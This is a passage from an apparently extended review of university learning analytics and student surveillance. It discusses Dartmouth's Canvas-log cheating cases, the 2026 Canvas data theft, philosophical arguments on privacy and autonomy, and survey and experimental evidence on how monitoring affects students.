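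Dartmouth replied that it had looked for a sequence of requests, from the home page to a relevant study page, and had discounted automated activity. A sequence is better evidence than a single request, but the scale of the search weakened it. If background requests produced the suspicious sequence in one exam in a hundred (an invented figure), a search of 3,000 exams would flag about 30 of them even if every student were honest. The same sequence would be much stronger evidence if a lecturer had already seen the student looking at a second screen.

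A university can make the evidence look stronger by sharing only the log rows that fit the accusation. EFF advises accused students to ask for the whole log. If a phone opened neurology slides during a neurology exam, and a dozen files from other courses in the same minute, the extra rows suggest that the phone was synchronising automatically. At Dartmouth, students who had help from technical experts had their charges dropped quickly, while EFF observed that others without such help were left waiting.

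Instructure, which makes Canvas, advises universities against using its data to police students but leaves them free to do so. Canvas's guide for administrators now states that page views "should not be used to assess academic integrity". Instructure's *The Canvas Way vs. Cheating Forensics* also discourages this, but accepts that quiz data can sometimes point to cheating and tells universities to use such data at their own risk. The company approves of using its data to find at-risk students. Blackboard told EFF in 2021 that it did not recommend using its logs alone to detect misconduct.

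Dartmouth also responded to the affair by restricting criticism. After students posted anonymously about the cases on Instagram, the school issued a social media policy under which "disparaging" its members could lead to disciplinary review. It also warned that anonymous posts might still be traceable.

### The theft of Canvas data in 2026

University rules about who may search student records do not stop thieves, and a vendor that serves thousands of institutions gives them a single place to attack. In early May 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data from Canvas and threatened to publish them unless it was paid. Instructure, the company that runs Canvas, acknowledged a breach and on 6 May said it believed the incident was contained. The next day, with many American universities in the middle of final exams, the hackers replaced the Canvas login page with a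 ransom message. Instructure took the system offline, put up a notice about "scheduled maintenance", and restored the service by 8 May.

Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported the company's early statements and the group's claims, which establish quite different things.

| | Instructure's statement of 6 May | The hackers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Users at affected institutions | 275 million students and staff at nearly 9,000 institutions |
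| Contact details | Names, email addresses and student ID numbers | Names, email addresses and phone numbers |
| Messages | Messages among users | Several billion private messages |
| Passwords, birth dates, government IDs, financial data | No evidence of theft | None reported |

The 275 million figure remains a claim by a group that is demanding money and so has a reason to exaggerate. The number of institutions is easier to believe because the University of Melbourne, which was itself a victim, says thousands of Canvas clients were affected. *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) puts the number of affected British institutions at about 160.

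Instructure traced the intrusion to a problem with its free accounts for teachers and temporarily closed them. Dipan Mann, who runs a security firm, said this was at least the third time in eight months that ShinyHunters had breached the company, counting a theft of University of Pennsylvania files in September 2025 as the first. Penn's student newspaper had linked that theft partly to access through Canvas, but Instructure had treated it as a problem affecting one customer.

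On 11 May Instructure announced a deal with the hackers. Its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says that the group returned the data, and Deseret News (2026) reports that the company also received "shred logs" as digital confirmation that the hackers had destroyed the remaining copies. Instructure did not disclose whether it paid, according to Education Week (2026). ShinyHunters had already removed the company from its list of victims, which such groups usually do only after a payment or an agreement to negotiate. A deletion log shows at most that someone deleted one set of files, so anyone whose messages were stolen has to trust the hackers that no other copy exists.

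American authorities responded mainly by asking questions. Members of Congress asked Instructure's leaders for a briefing. *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from Federal Student Aid, the office that runs federal grants and loans, refers universities to a 12 May letter from the Department of Education to Instructure about student privacy. The department was still in contact with the company at the end of the month. *Between a Breach and a Hard Place*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Michael Klein, who works at the think tank and coordinated the response among state officials. He later said that the lack of federal capacity had made him feel like "one person holding together a sector".

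Universities took months to learn what data had been stolen. Instructure first told the University of Melbourne that the data appeared to include usernames, email addresses and course names. It took until September for the company to provide data confirming that Canvas messages from 2019 to May 2026 were involved, according to the university's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026, updated in October). The university has contacted a small number of students whose messages may put them at greater risk of identity theft. It understands that the data are not public and is still analysing them.

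Messages reveal more than clicks because students use them to explain why an essay is late. The university now reminds students not to send confidential or health information through Canvas and asks them to request extensions through a separate, secure portal. It also offers confidential support to anyone worried about what they wrote, including students with court orders or experience of family violence. The advice may protect students who enrol next year, but a student who told her tutor about an illness in 2019 could not have known that the message could still be stolen seven years later.

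## Why monitoring may weaken a student's autonomy

Rubel and Jones argued in 2016 that monitoring may take away some of a student's power to run her own life, even if her data stay safe, her adviser is kind, and she passes a course she would otherwise have failed. This loss is harder to notice than the harm from a false accusation or a stolen message.

### Privacy from whom, and about what

Philosophers disagree about what privacy is. Rubel and Jones treat it as a relation between a person, a kind of information, and someone else who might have access to it. Saying that a student "has privacy" therefore means little without specifying the information and who might see it. Her grades may be private from an employer but not from her adviser. She loses privacy when someone else becomes more able to get the information, even if nobody looks. A university therefore reduces its students' privacy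 as soon as it gives a new group of staff access to their Canvas page views, though that alone doesn't settle whether it has wronged them.

Specifying who may know what about a student blocks the assumption that whatever one part of a university may know, the rest may know too. A lecturer has to read weekly quizzes and essays to mark them, but that gives the university no reason to collect the same work for its own study of how writing develops. The lecturer may also want students to write without thinking about a wider audience. If records of study habits turn out to predict who will be a good employee, employers will ask for them, and students competing for jobs will often agree to share them. Students can also gain privacy from one party but not another. The dashboard by Ma and colleagues, for example, hides transcripts from the lecturer but not from the AI that summarises them.

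### How privacy bears on autonomy

Rubel and Jones connect privacy with autonomy in three ways. The simplest is that people choose privacy. A student may not want anyone to watch her write a bad first draft or spend four hours on an exercise that others finish in one. If she values that privacy for her own reasons, other people have a reason to respect it.

Students seem to value autonomy. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), 132 participants compared six ethical principles, two at a time, for university systems that use AI to interpret students' behaviour. Each principle appeared in 660 comparisons. Participants chose autonomy in 515 of them (78 per cent) and privacy in 462 (70 per cent), more often than fairness, transparency, accuracy or benefit to learning. However, they did not have to give anything up when choosing, so the result does not show how much help students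 would forgo to keep their privacy.

People may also need privacy to think for themselves. Someone who is being watched may start making decisions by the observer's values without noticing. A student who opens an optional reading only so that the log will show it is pretending and knows it. But if she comes to believe that studying well means logging in every day, the measure has replaced her own judgement, although nobody ordered her to change her mind.

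Autonomy also depends on knowledge. People need information to make decisions, and Rubel and Jones add that they also need it to understand their own situation, even when it would not change what they do. Suppose an adviser calls a student because a model flagged her, but the student believes the adviser simply thought of her. She might have welcomed the call either way, but she is still mistaken about how the university sees her.

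A university can find it hard to protect both students' knowledge and their independence. Telling students about the monitoring gives them a more accurate picture of their situation, but students who know may start behaving for the observer's benefit, a chilling effect that Rubel and Jones acknowledge is possible. Not telling them avoids this effect but keeps them ignorant. Collecting less data, or letting fewer people see it, reduces both problems.

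### Behaviour that is none of the university's business

Some early supporters of learning analytics wanted to gather any data they could find and look for patterns later. The principle behind this, which Rubel and Jones call the "relevance view", is that a university may collect whatever helps to explain or improve results. Since nobody can know beforehand which facts will predict grades, the principle excludes nothing. A student's religion, her politics and her friends' marks might all be relevant.

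One stricter test would bar a university from collecting data about behaviour it has no legitimate reason to influence. This follows from the purpose of learning analytics, which is to identify what is associated with failure and then intervene. If intervening would be wrong, the university no longer has that reason to collect the data.

Suppose students who are active in politics tend to get lower grades. A university with records of both could advise a struggling student to spend less time campaigning. Rubel and Jones think a public university should not do this, because of liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not favour one idea of a good life over another. If neutrality concerns only the state's reasons, the advice might be acceptable, since the university wants the student to pass and takes no side in politics. If it also concerns effects, the advice is wrong, because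 it interferes with something many people regard as central to their lives. Rubel and Jones rely on the version about effects, so their case is weaker for a reader who accepts only the version about reasons.

They also answer the objection that no university plans to give such advice. A university that will never act on the data has no reason to hold them for learning analytics. Private universities are not bound by neutrality in the same way, but those that claim to welcome students of all convictions have taken on a similar duty.

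Log-ins to the learning management system pass the test more easily. A lecturer may properly urge a student to open the week's reading, so the university may have a reason to record whether she did. Its reason for recording that she opened it at three in the morning is more doubtful, since adults usually decide for themselves when to sleep. A Wi-Fi record that places her near the prayer room every Friday would fail the test if the university used it to predict her grades, though the network may need the same record to carry her traffic.

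The sit-in at Melbourne shows how hard the test can be to apply to a single record. The university had good reason to stop people from occupying a building where classes were due to meet, but not to discourage lawful protest. A Wi-Fi log entry from Arts West doesn't show whether a student was occupying the building or protesting lawfully.

The test also covers only behaviour, so it cannot be used to decide whether race or parents' education belongs in a risk score. Applied outside analytics, it would forbid too much, because a university may reasonably record a student's religious holidays to move her exam without wanting to change her observance. It also works only where people agree on what a university's business is. If officials think that business includes students' sleep, drinking and friendships, the test allows them to collect a great deal of data.

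### What a university is for

Rubel and Jones call their remaining objection the "wide question", because better rules about access and collection would not settle it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Grades and graduation rates matter as evidence of something else. If they were the aim, a university could give everyone high marks and a diploma.
2. The goods behind them include critical thinking, citizenship, communication and the ability to live with different kinds of people, as well as preparation for work. Rubel and Jones take this list from Derek Bok's book *Our Underachieving Colleges*.
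3. Several of these goods consist partly of autonomy. A citizen, for example, has to be able to form her own view of what is worth pursuing, and to revise it.
4. Privacy is one of the conditions of autonomy.
5. Wide monitoring reduces privacy, so a university that monitors students to improve their results may weaken some of the abilities that those results should reflect.

Preparation for work is the easiest of these goods to measure, through employment and income. Rubel and Jones therefore fear that universities will give it too much weight and nudge students towards subjects in which they are likely to succeed rather than ones that interest them.

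The argument's strength depends mostly on its fourth step, and privacy could be a condition of autonomy even if some losses of privacy do no noticeable damage. A person who shares a flat has less privacy than one who lives alone, but usually thinks for herself just as well. Rubel and Jones claim only that monitoring conflicts with students' autonomy "potentially, and to some extent". They conclude that a university may use a system that promotes autonomy on balance, but should not use one that pushes students in directions not based on their own reasons.

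Zeide and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Learner Privacy in MOOCs and Virtual Education*, raise a similar worry about companies that offer online courses independently of universities. They fear that these companies' data practices will discourage learners from speaking freely, narrow what they explore, and reduce learning to whatever brings a measurable economic return.

### Contextual integrity

The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge a use of data without first showing that it changed how anyone thinks. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that collecting and sharing information should follow the norms of the setting it comes from. Friends, doctors and lecturers all learn things about a person, but with different expectations about who else will be told. Downes, in *Contemporary Privacy Theory Contributions to Learning Analytics*, quotes her description of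 privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than a right to secrecy or control.

Diamantis's critical 2025 article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, sets out the five features that define a flow of information. These features can be applied to a student's essay and to the Melbourne investigation.

| Feature | An essay handed in for marking | Wi-Fi records used in the sit-in cases |
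|---|---|---|
| Subject | The student | The student |
| Sender | The student | The university's network staff |
| Recipient | Her lecturer | Staff investigating misconduct |
| Type of information | Her finished work | Her rough location |
| Condition for passing it on | The lecturer will mark it | The university collected it to run the network |

Under Nissenbaum's theory, an analyst judges a new practice in two steps. The first is to find an established setting that resembles it and ask whether the new flow of information follows that setting's norms. A flow that departs from them is suspect but may still be acceptable, so the second step is to ask whether it serves general moral and political values or the setting's own purposes. Melbourne's use of Wi-Fi records fails the first step, and the university's appeal to safety and teaching belongs to the second. The privacy regulator applied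 Victorian law, not Nissenbaum's theory, but asked much the same questions about purpose and expectation.

For learning analytics, the second step leads back to Rubel and Jones, because nobody can judge whether a flow of student data serves the purposes of education without saying what those purposes are. A great deal of monitoring will be acceptable if the purpose is only to produce graduates, but less will be if it is also to produce people who can judge for themselves.

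Choosing a setting for comparison is difficult. Scholars who use the theory have compared internet search engines with public libraries. An optional reading in the LMS could resemble a classroom, where the lecturer can see who has turned up, or a library, where staff may delete the record once a book comes back. Letting the lecturer see who opened the reading is acceptable under the first comparison but suspect under the second. Diamantis reports that several critics consider the theory ambiguous for such reasons, and predicts that companies with good lawyers would exploit the ambiguity in court.

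Expectations also change. Students who accept Melbourne's new Wi-Fi terms can no longer call the tracking unexpected, although it reveals just as much as before. A theory that starts from existing norms gives weaker protection once a practice becomes normal, unless people also take the harder second step.

Jones and McCoy, in *Privacy in Practice*, note that existing norms sometimes give universities no clear direction, so staff make sensitive decisions according to their own values. Over four months, they interviewed one institutional researcher twelve times about her work analysing enrolment and retention at a public university. They asked what she was doing, why, how she could do it differently and who might care, and she began to consider privacy more explicitly in some of her work. One case proves little about universities in general, but it suggests that some intrusive habits persist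 because nobody has asked about them.

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that consent is not sufficient because people cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree. On this view, getting students to agree to monitoring cannot replace studying norms, though it might seem simpler.

### The comparison with a prison

Critics of monitoring often mention the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that one watchman could observe any prisoner at any time. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used it to explain how people come to discipline themselves. A prisoner who believes he may be being watched behaves as though he is.

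Wintrup argues in *Higher Education's Panopticon* that risk-scoring systems divide students into opposite types, such as "at risk" and "likely to persist", and then watch the first group more closely. A student who fears the label may conform to whatever the system measures and may stop questioning what she is taught. She may also log in just to protect herself, since the university could treat an empty record as evidence against her in a later complaint or appeal. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) makes the related point that analytics shape how staff see students, as well as allowing universities to observe them.

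Wintrup's evidence comes from a survey of 974 learners in 35 countries who took free online courses open to anyone, and from interviews with ten who had finished their courses. Late-night Facebook conversations with a classmate on a small Pacific island had helped a retired nurse understand the harm done by mining. An engineer had set up a discussion group that the tutors did not monitor. Others skipped the videos or watched them while cooking. The platform's data would have missed most of what these people learned. They also said they enjoyed their freedom very much, which Wintrup connects with their belief that nobody was monitoring them individually. But they had volunteered to talk about courses they liked, and their freedom may have come more from the absence of grades than from the absence of monitoring.

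Being watched can also weaken trust. *Surveillance Practices, Risks and Responses in the Post Pandemic University* (Beetham, Collier and colleagues, 2022) argues that universities depend on trusting students to want to learn, and that data can become a substitute for that trust. It describes an unnamed institution that uses plagiarism software only after staff suspect a problem. Administrators there had heard that routine checks elsewhere drove nervous students to "free plagiarism checkers", many of which collect data for businesses that sell essays. The example comes from the writers' experience and is meant to prompt discussion, so it does not show how often this happens. The paper also says that monitoring is not always oppressive and that records can help staff support students.

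Trust also needs some room for failure. Griffiths (2020), in *The Ethical Issues of Learning Analytics in Their Historical Context*, quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried: "There can be no trust where there is no possibility of error." If an adviser calls whenever a student falls two days behind, the student never has a chance to notice and recover on her own, and the adviser never learns that she could have.

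The comparison with a prison fails in one important respect, because Bentham's prisoners know about the watchman. Students are mostly unaware of how institutions use predictions and targeted messages to shape what they do, according to Jones's research brief (2022) for FPF, an American privacy think tank. A student cannot discipline herself for an observer she doesn't know about. The better complaint in her case concerns knowledge, since the university has left her mistaken about her own situation.

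The comparison fits better where students know they are being monitored and have much to lose. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) applies it to software that locks down a student's computer during an exam and to webcams that track her eyes. But exams last only a few hours, and invigilators watched students long before there were webcams. International students in Britain are a stronger case, because the attendance checks for the Home Office continue throughout the course.

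### When the system does the planning

German critics of learning analytics fear that students may look disciplined while working towards targets they did not set. The system measures the gap between a student's data and a desired value, and the student works to close it. *Student Autonomy and Learning Analytics* (Weydner-Volkmann and Bär, 2024) explains this fear with an example similar to a thermostat, which regulates a room's temperature without help, but to a setting that somebody else chose.

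Suppose an app tells a student that most successful students have started the essay by now, so she starts. The message helps her that evening, but after three years of such messages she may have handed in every essay on time and still not know how to decide when to begin one. Letting her enter her own goals does not entirely solve this, because she may enter the goals everybody expects, such as high marks and a quick degree.

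The education researcher Gabi Reinmann, whom Weydner-Volkmann and Bär follow, distinguishes three abilities that people often confuse. Self-regulation means keeping oneself at work, such as by finding a quiet room. Self-direction means using the choices a university allows, such as which course to take. Self-determination means reconciling one's own aims and values with the demands of other people. A reminder about Friday's deadline may help with self-regulation without affecting the other two, but a message that recommends an easier major affects self-determination. The fear that prompts will replace students' planning is therefore more serious for some messages than for others, and a university that counts them all as "nudges" will miss this difference.

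### Whether being watched changes anything

Monitoring may have no effect on how students think, and Rubel and Jones accept that their wide question would then go away. Whether it has an effect is mainly a factual matter, which researchers can investigate by comparing what students do with and without monitoring. It is also partly conceptual, because someone has to decide what makes an action a student's own. For example, an attendance record cannot show whether a student who attends more because the university counts attendance gave in to pressure or welcomed a push towards something she already wanted to do.

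Defenders who argue that monitoring does not change students' behaviour face a difficulty, because they monitor students in order to change it. They can say that the adviser's call changes behaviour and the recording does not. Critics have a similar problem. British trials of emails and phone notifications found no measurable effect on attendance, and critics who cite them to show that prompts do not help can hardly claim that the same prompts control students' lives. But those trials did not test whether monitored students chose safer essay topics or asked fewer awkward questions.

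Even if monitoring did not affect how students think, a student who valued her privacy would lose some of it, and a student who did not know about her risk score would misunderstand her situation. Rubel and Jones also point out that anyone who denies that observation affects independence may have to give up objections to many other kinds of surveillance.

### Whether a degree makes up for the loss

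Leaving without a degree, and perhaps with debt, can narrow a person's choices for decades. If an alert keeps a student enrolled, it may increase her autonomy more than recording her data reduces it. Rubel and Jones accept that this is possible and say it depends on how a university builds and uses the system.

Much of this reply depends on factual claims, which the trials of alerts and advising support only for some kinds of data and help. Helping one student can also disadvantage another. Rubel and Jones describe a statistics course in which the grading curve always stops a quarter of the class from continuing. If the lecturer gives extra help to the students the system flags, and they succeed, others will fall into the bottom quarter instead.

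Raising graduation rates may not give students more choice. Jones and McCoy imagine a university that steers students into programmes where a model predicts they have at least a 75 per cent chance of success. In this scenario, graduation rates rise, but some graduates end up in careers that bore them.

The rest of the reply depends on two value judgments: whether greater freedom later justifies interfering with a student now, and whether the university or the student should decide that. Rubel and Jones illustrate one answer with a woman who has promised to water a friend's plants and would rather not go out in the rain. They think her discomfort should not count at all in deciding whether to keep the promise. If privacy works like that promise, or like a legal right, a slightly better retention rate cannot override it.

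If students had an absolute right not to be monitored without permission, an adviser could not look at a student's falling grades without asking, which few people would accept. A right that only large benefits can override is more plausible, but it requires universities to know how large the benefits of monitoring are. *Learning Analytics within Higher Education* (2023) finds the same conflict in the principles of an American standards body, the Council for the Advancement of Standards in Higher Education, under which universities should both respect autonomy and do good. It concludes that many current practices could count as violations, and suggests that giving students a say could satisfy both principles.

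### Grades and attendance registers

Students already accept that universities grade their work and check whether they come to class. Griffiths, who has promoted learning analytics for years, observes that strictly requiring prior consent would conflict with the universal practice of keeping such records. This is a good reply to the claim that every named record violates a student's autonomy. It also applies to much of risk scoring, because many models rely heavily on grades.

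University data systems can record more about a student than essays and class registers do. A student hands in an essay to be judged and can keep her drafts to herself, but a log of page views records her work before she is ready to be judged. Rubel and Jones give the example of a demanding technical course in which some students need far more practice than others. If those students thought the lecturer could see how many hours they practised, they might be embarrassed and practise less, so a lecturer might sensibly have the learning management system hide those hours. A register covers only one class, whereas Wi-Fi records can track a student between buildings all day.

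Students may accept less monitoring when they know more about it. Beetham and colleagues cite surveys in which most students seem relaxed about data, though many do not know how their university uses it. How much students' acceptance should count is a question of value, not of fact. Rubel and Jones hold that a choice between unattractive options is not autonomous, and students cannot earn a degree without being graded. Putting up with a record of their grades does not mean they agree to other records.

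### Tools that serve the student's own plans

Weydner-Volkmann and Bär take the thermostat objection seriously but do not think it makes learning analytics inherently wrong. They follow the philosopher Beate Rössler, who holds that nobody is free of outside pressure and that people are autonomous when they can deal with conflicting demands in a way they have decided for themselves. Reliable information helps them do this. For example, a part-time student with two children may want to know whether her plan to finish in seven years is realistic, and a tool that compares her progress with that plan can help her judge. Even a frightening forecast need not reduce her autonomy, as long as she can understand it, see several possible responses, and weigh them by her own preferences.

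Their proposals would change what most dashboards do. A tool should prompt a student to assess her own progress before or alongside showing her the figures. It should let her set her own timetable, which need not match the official length of the degree. It should show several routes that earlier students took instead of one "optimal" path, and should not steer her towards courses where she is likely to get high marks. It should also make its limits clear, as the writing tool AcaWriter does by warning users that they may have written "beautifully crafted nonsense".

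Weydner-Volkmann and Bär cite a review of 54 papers from 2011 to 2019 that found little evidence of the expected improvements from such tools, mainly because the tools measured students more than they gave them feedback.

Deciding whose aims a tool should serve requires a value judgment, which becomes difficult when a student is thinking of leaving. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär say that messages should make clear that people can continue learning outside the university. But a university has a reason not to send that message if it loses tuition income when a student leaves.

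The effect on a student's autonomy also depends on who else can see her plan and progress. If only she can see them, she gains information without giving up privacy to her adviser, though Rubel and Jones warn that a student who sees a red light may simply conclude that she is no good. If the same data also puts her on the adviser's list, she has a reason to enter a plan that will keep her off it.

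## How students respond to being monitored

Monitoring can change a student's behaviour only through what she believes the university can see. She may underestimate this if nobody has told her that the system logs her activity, or overestimate it if she thinks the system can do more than it can.

### What students know about the data

Dowell and Greenhalgh (2024), in *Information Flow Solipsism in Canvas*, tested students' knowledge of what data Canvas collects. In spring 2023, 591 undergraduates at a large research university in the south-eastern United States took their survey for research credit. One question listed 23 kinds of data and asked which of them Canvas collects. Canvas collects 21 of them, and Dowell and Greenhalgh added the other two, the student's astrological sign and mother's maiden name, as wrong answers.

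Nearly all the students knew that Canvas holds the records they see every week, including their names (95 per cent) and their grades and uploaded files (91 per cent). But only 37 per cent knew that it records which content they click on, 33 per cent that it records when they last viewed an item, and 30 per cent that it records their location. Students knew least about the log data that the early-warning systems at universities such as Indiana rely on.

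Students with more than five years' experience of Canvas did only slightly better on the survey than those with less than a year's, answering 50 per cent of the questions correctly compared with 48 per cent. Dowell and Greenhalgh explain this with the idea in their title, which they take from the researcher Nicholas Proferes. People learn the parts of a platform that its screens show them and stay unaware of the rest, so using the platform more does not teach them what it logs.

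The survey scored "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the low figures include students who said they did not know as well as students who were mistaken. Just over half of the sample were first-years, a third studied business, and all had chosen this survey from several on offer. The percentages might differ somewhat at other universities, but the sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between grades and clicks.

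Some students thought Canvas could do more than it can. A third believed that it could compare their grades with their activity on major social media platforms, a feature that Dowell and Greenhalgh had invented, and another 49 per cent were unsure. Others were unaware of a form of monitoring that Canvas does allow. Only 16 per cent recognised "observer", a role for a parent or adviser who follows a student's progress, as part of Canvas, but 19 per cent said later in the survey that they had had an observer in a course.

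Canvas's public documentation already answers most of the survey's questions. Dowell and Greenhalgh conclude in *The Cost of Clicks* that universities have to teach students about the data because publishing the documents has not been enough.

Interviews help explain why so few students look into how they are monitored. *We're being tracked at all times* (2020), by Kyle Jones, Dorothea Salo and colleagues, reports on more than 100 interviews with undergraduates at eight American institutions. Salo is the lecturer who objected to Wisconsin's advising pilot. According to Dowell and Greenhalgh, the students mostly assumed that their universities used LMS data to improve their education, and they often felt powerless over how much information the required platforms collected. Both attitudes give students little reason to ask what is logged. Interviews cannot show how common each attitude is,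 but they suggest that silence is poor evidence of consent. Students' trust also depends on what they believe the data is used for, and the protesters at Melbourne found that this belief could be wrong.

### What students want

Most students like the idea of analytics when a survey describes it as a service. *Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics* (Asatryan, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 553 students at a German university of applied sciences in 2022 and 2023. The survey had 12 statements, five about data protection and seven about analytics. Students rated each statement, such as "The university will regularly update me about my learning progress", from 1 to 7, once for how much they would like it to happen and once for how much they expected it to.

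A clustering program then sorted the students into four types by grouping those who gave similar answers. The shares in the table are estimates based on the published averages.

| Group | Share of students | Want data protection | Expect data protection | Want analytics | Expect analytics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | about 39% | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Realists | about 31% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
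| Cautious | about 15% | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Indifferent | about 15% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| All students | 100% | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

About 70 per cent of the students wanted analytics, and the 15 per cent called Cautious leaned slightly against it, with an average score just below the midpoint of the scale. This is good news for universities that want to offer such services, but it is weaker evidence that students accept monitoring, because all seven statements about analytics described something useful to the student. None covered whether students would mind an adviser seeing what time they had logged in. The students who most wanted analytics wanted data protection as much as anyone, including the right to refuse consent before the university collected any of their educational data.

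Of the things Asatryan and colleagues asked about, students least expected that teaching staff would have a duty to help if the data showed that a student was at risk of failing. The researchers handed out the questionnaire in class, so they probably missed many of the students who had stopped attending, whose opinions of early-warning systems would be especially useful.

Students' answers also depend on what they are asked. Ifenthaler and Schumacher (2016) asked 330 German students about particular kinds of data. According to eCampusOntario's summary, the students were not willing to share all their data, especially personal information and traces such as their online times and downloads. Students can want progress reports but dislike the recording needed to produce them. They may not see the contradiction, because most do not know how the reports work.

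Students give reasons in conversation that rating scales don't capture. For *Empowering learners with personalised learning approaches*, Tsai, Perrotta and Gašević (2020) held focus groups with 26 students and 18 teaching staff at a British university. The students accepted that learning was their own responsibility but wanted more guidance than they were getting. An autistic student described being lonely for a year and a half while the university sent out more general information than the student could sort through. Another said that "sometimes freedom just makes you lost" and wanted staff to point out the best route to a career.

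The staff worried more about students' independence than the students did. One lecturer thought that part of higher education was "the freedom to fail on your own", and another feared that universities were spoon-feeding students to raise their satisfaction scores. So critics who say that analytics weakens autonomy are sometimes defending independence that students say they would give up for better advice. Students may be right that they need this advice in their first year, but lecturers may also be right that students will need independence after they graduate.

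Yet the students did not want staff to reduce them to numbers, they distrusted sharing data with outside companies, and one pointed out that agreeing to the university's use of data was a condition of enrolling. Only one of the 26 had any experience of learning analytics, so the rest were judging a system they had just heard described. In focus groups with 44 undergraduates at three other British universities, students' attitudes to their digital footprint depended on whether they saw a threat to their privacy and identity, and some who saw none were indifferent. Such opinions could change quickly after a single case like Melbourne's.

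### Why being watched may reduce interest

Psychologists were studying how surveillance affects motivation long before universities had learning analytics. In 1975 Mark Lepper and David Greene gave 80 children aged four and five a new activity to try. They told some of the children that a television camera would monitor them and did not monitor the others. Separately, they promised some children the chance to play with very attractive toys as a reward, and did not tell the others about the reward in advance. Two weeks later, they recorded how interested the children were in the same activity in their classrooms, without the children noticing. Children who had been monitored showed less interest than those who had not, and children who had expected a reward showed less interest than those who had not.

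Lepper and Greene measured what the children did when nobody was checking, which is much better evidence than asking people how surveillance makes them feel. The usual explanation is that a child who plays for a reward or an observer comes to see that as her reason for playing, so she has less reason to continue once it is gone. This can only happen if she liked the activity to begin with, so a student who finds a compulsory statistics quiz dull has little interest to lose. The result matters more for optional reading, extra problem sets, or an essay topic a student might have followed out of curiosity. Even there, one session with a four-year-old is weak evidence about the effects of three years of page-view logs that an adult student may not know about.

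The watcher's perceived motive seems to matter too. Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson followed up this work in 1993 and found that people lost interest when they thought the watcher wanted to control or evaluate them, but not when they thought the watcher was merely curious. This would be somewhat reassuring for a university if its students believed it watched them only to help.

Self-determination theory is the main psychological account of such results. Deci and Ryan (1987) divide intentional behaviour into self-determined behaviour, which a person endorses, and controlled behaviour, which a person carries out under pressure. Opening a reading only to avoid an adviser's call is intentional but controlled. The theory began as a narrow account of intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake, and Ryan and Deci (2019) describe how it grew into a general theory of motivation, personality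 and wellness.

The theory now holds that people need autonomy, competence and good relationships with others, and that their motivation suffers when a situation frustrates these needs. Motivation can be autonomous even when a task isn't enjoyable. A student may find Spanish verb tables tedious but learn them because she wants to talk to her grandmother. Controlled motivation comes from rewards, punishments or guilt. Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci report that in education, settings that support autonomy strengthen autonomous motivation, while controlling settings weaken it and strengthen controlled motivation.

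Under the theory, not all monitoring is harmful. A message saying that a student has missed two quizzes might help her feel competent, because she can use the information, or it might feel like pressure. The prediction depends on how she takes the message. This is a sensible view of people, but it makes the theory less useful in policy arguments, since either side can explain away an awkward result by saying that students took the message the other way. A fair test would have to measure both how students took the message and what they did next.

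The theory's idea of autonomy is also narrower than the one Rubel and Jones defend. Psychologists usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel, and a student who does not know about her risk score may feel perfectly free.

### Watched by software or by a person

Early-warning systems use software for part of the monitoring, and people may mind this more than being monitored by staff. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments on this difference, two of them with participants from a university in the north-eastern United States.

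In the first university experiment, 157 people, mostly the age of first-year students, joined a video call and worked in groups on ideas for a theme park. Researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating them, and told others that an artificial intelligence (AI) was. The "AI" was an ordinary video-call account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group got a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each participant then had five minutes to think up attractions alone. Those who believed AI was watching produced less and criticised the surveillance more.

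The participants in this experiment had met the human assistant, which might have explained the difference. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people and showed both watchers only as a name on the screen. They got the same results, and also found that participants felt less autonomous under the supposed AI. In the other two experiments, 107 adults recalled occasions when a person or an algorithm had monitored them, and 814 imagined working in a call centre. Algorithmic monitoring again made people feel less autonomous, and they reported stronger intentions to resist it.

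Schlund and Zitek think people expect software to misjudge them because it cannot take their circumstances into account, so people restrict themselves to behaviour it cannot misread. One student they quote, who sat exams under automated monitoring, said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." Moving less during a two-hour exam may do a student little harm, but similar caution about which pages to open would matter more over a whole degree.

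The call-centre experiment also found that the loss of autonomy and the wish to resist both shrank when the supposed employer said that the algorithm was meant to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them. Universities usually describe learning analytics as a way to help students develop. If that description is what reduces these reactions, using the same records in a misconduct case could bring them back, both for the accused student and for anyone who hears about the case.

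None of the experiments included an unmonitored group. They show that monitoring by software is worse than monitoring by a person in these respects, but not how much harm either does compared with no monitoring. The university sessions lasted minutes, the watcher was always critical, and the call-centre participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job. Early-warning systems also usually put a human adviser between the software and the student, an arrangement Schlund and Zitek did not test.

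Workplace evidence is a useful check because employees, like students, live with monitoring for months. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. The 2002 working paper behind the article reports that a significant share of employees cheated more when the company checked them less, while a substantial share did not respond to the amount of checking. The article warns that monitoring may also damage the morale of employees who would have behaved honestly without it. A university that monitors every student to reach the few who are drifting away faces the same trade-off, although telemarketers who cheated harmed their employer, while a student who skips a reading mostly harms herself.

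### Whether students act for the log

Students who know that log-ins count might open pages they do not read or leave Canvas running to look engaged. One lecturer in Tsai and colleagues' focus groups feared this, and did not want analytics to make students all behave the same way "to satisfy an algorithm". The lecturer's prediction is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how often students do this.

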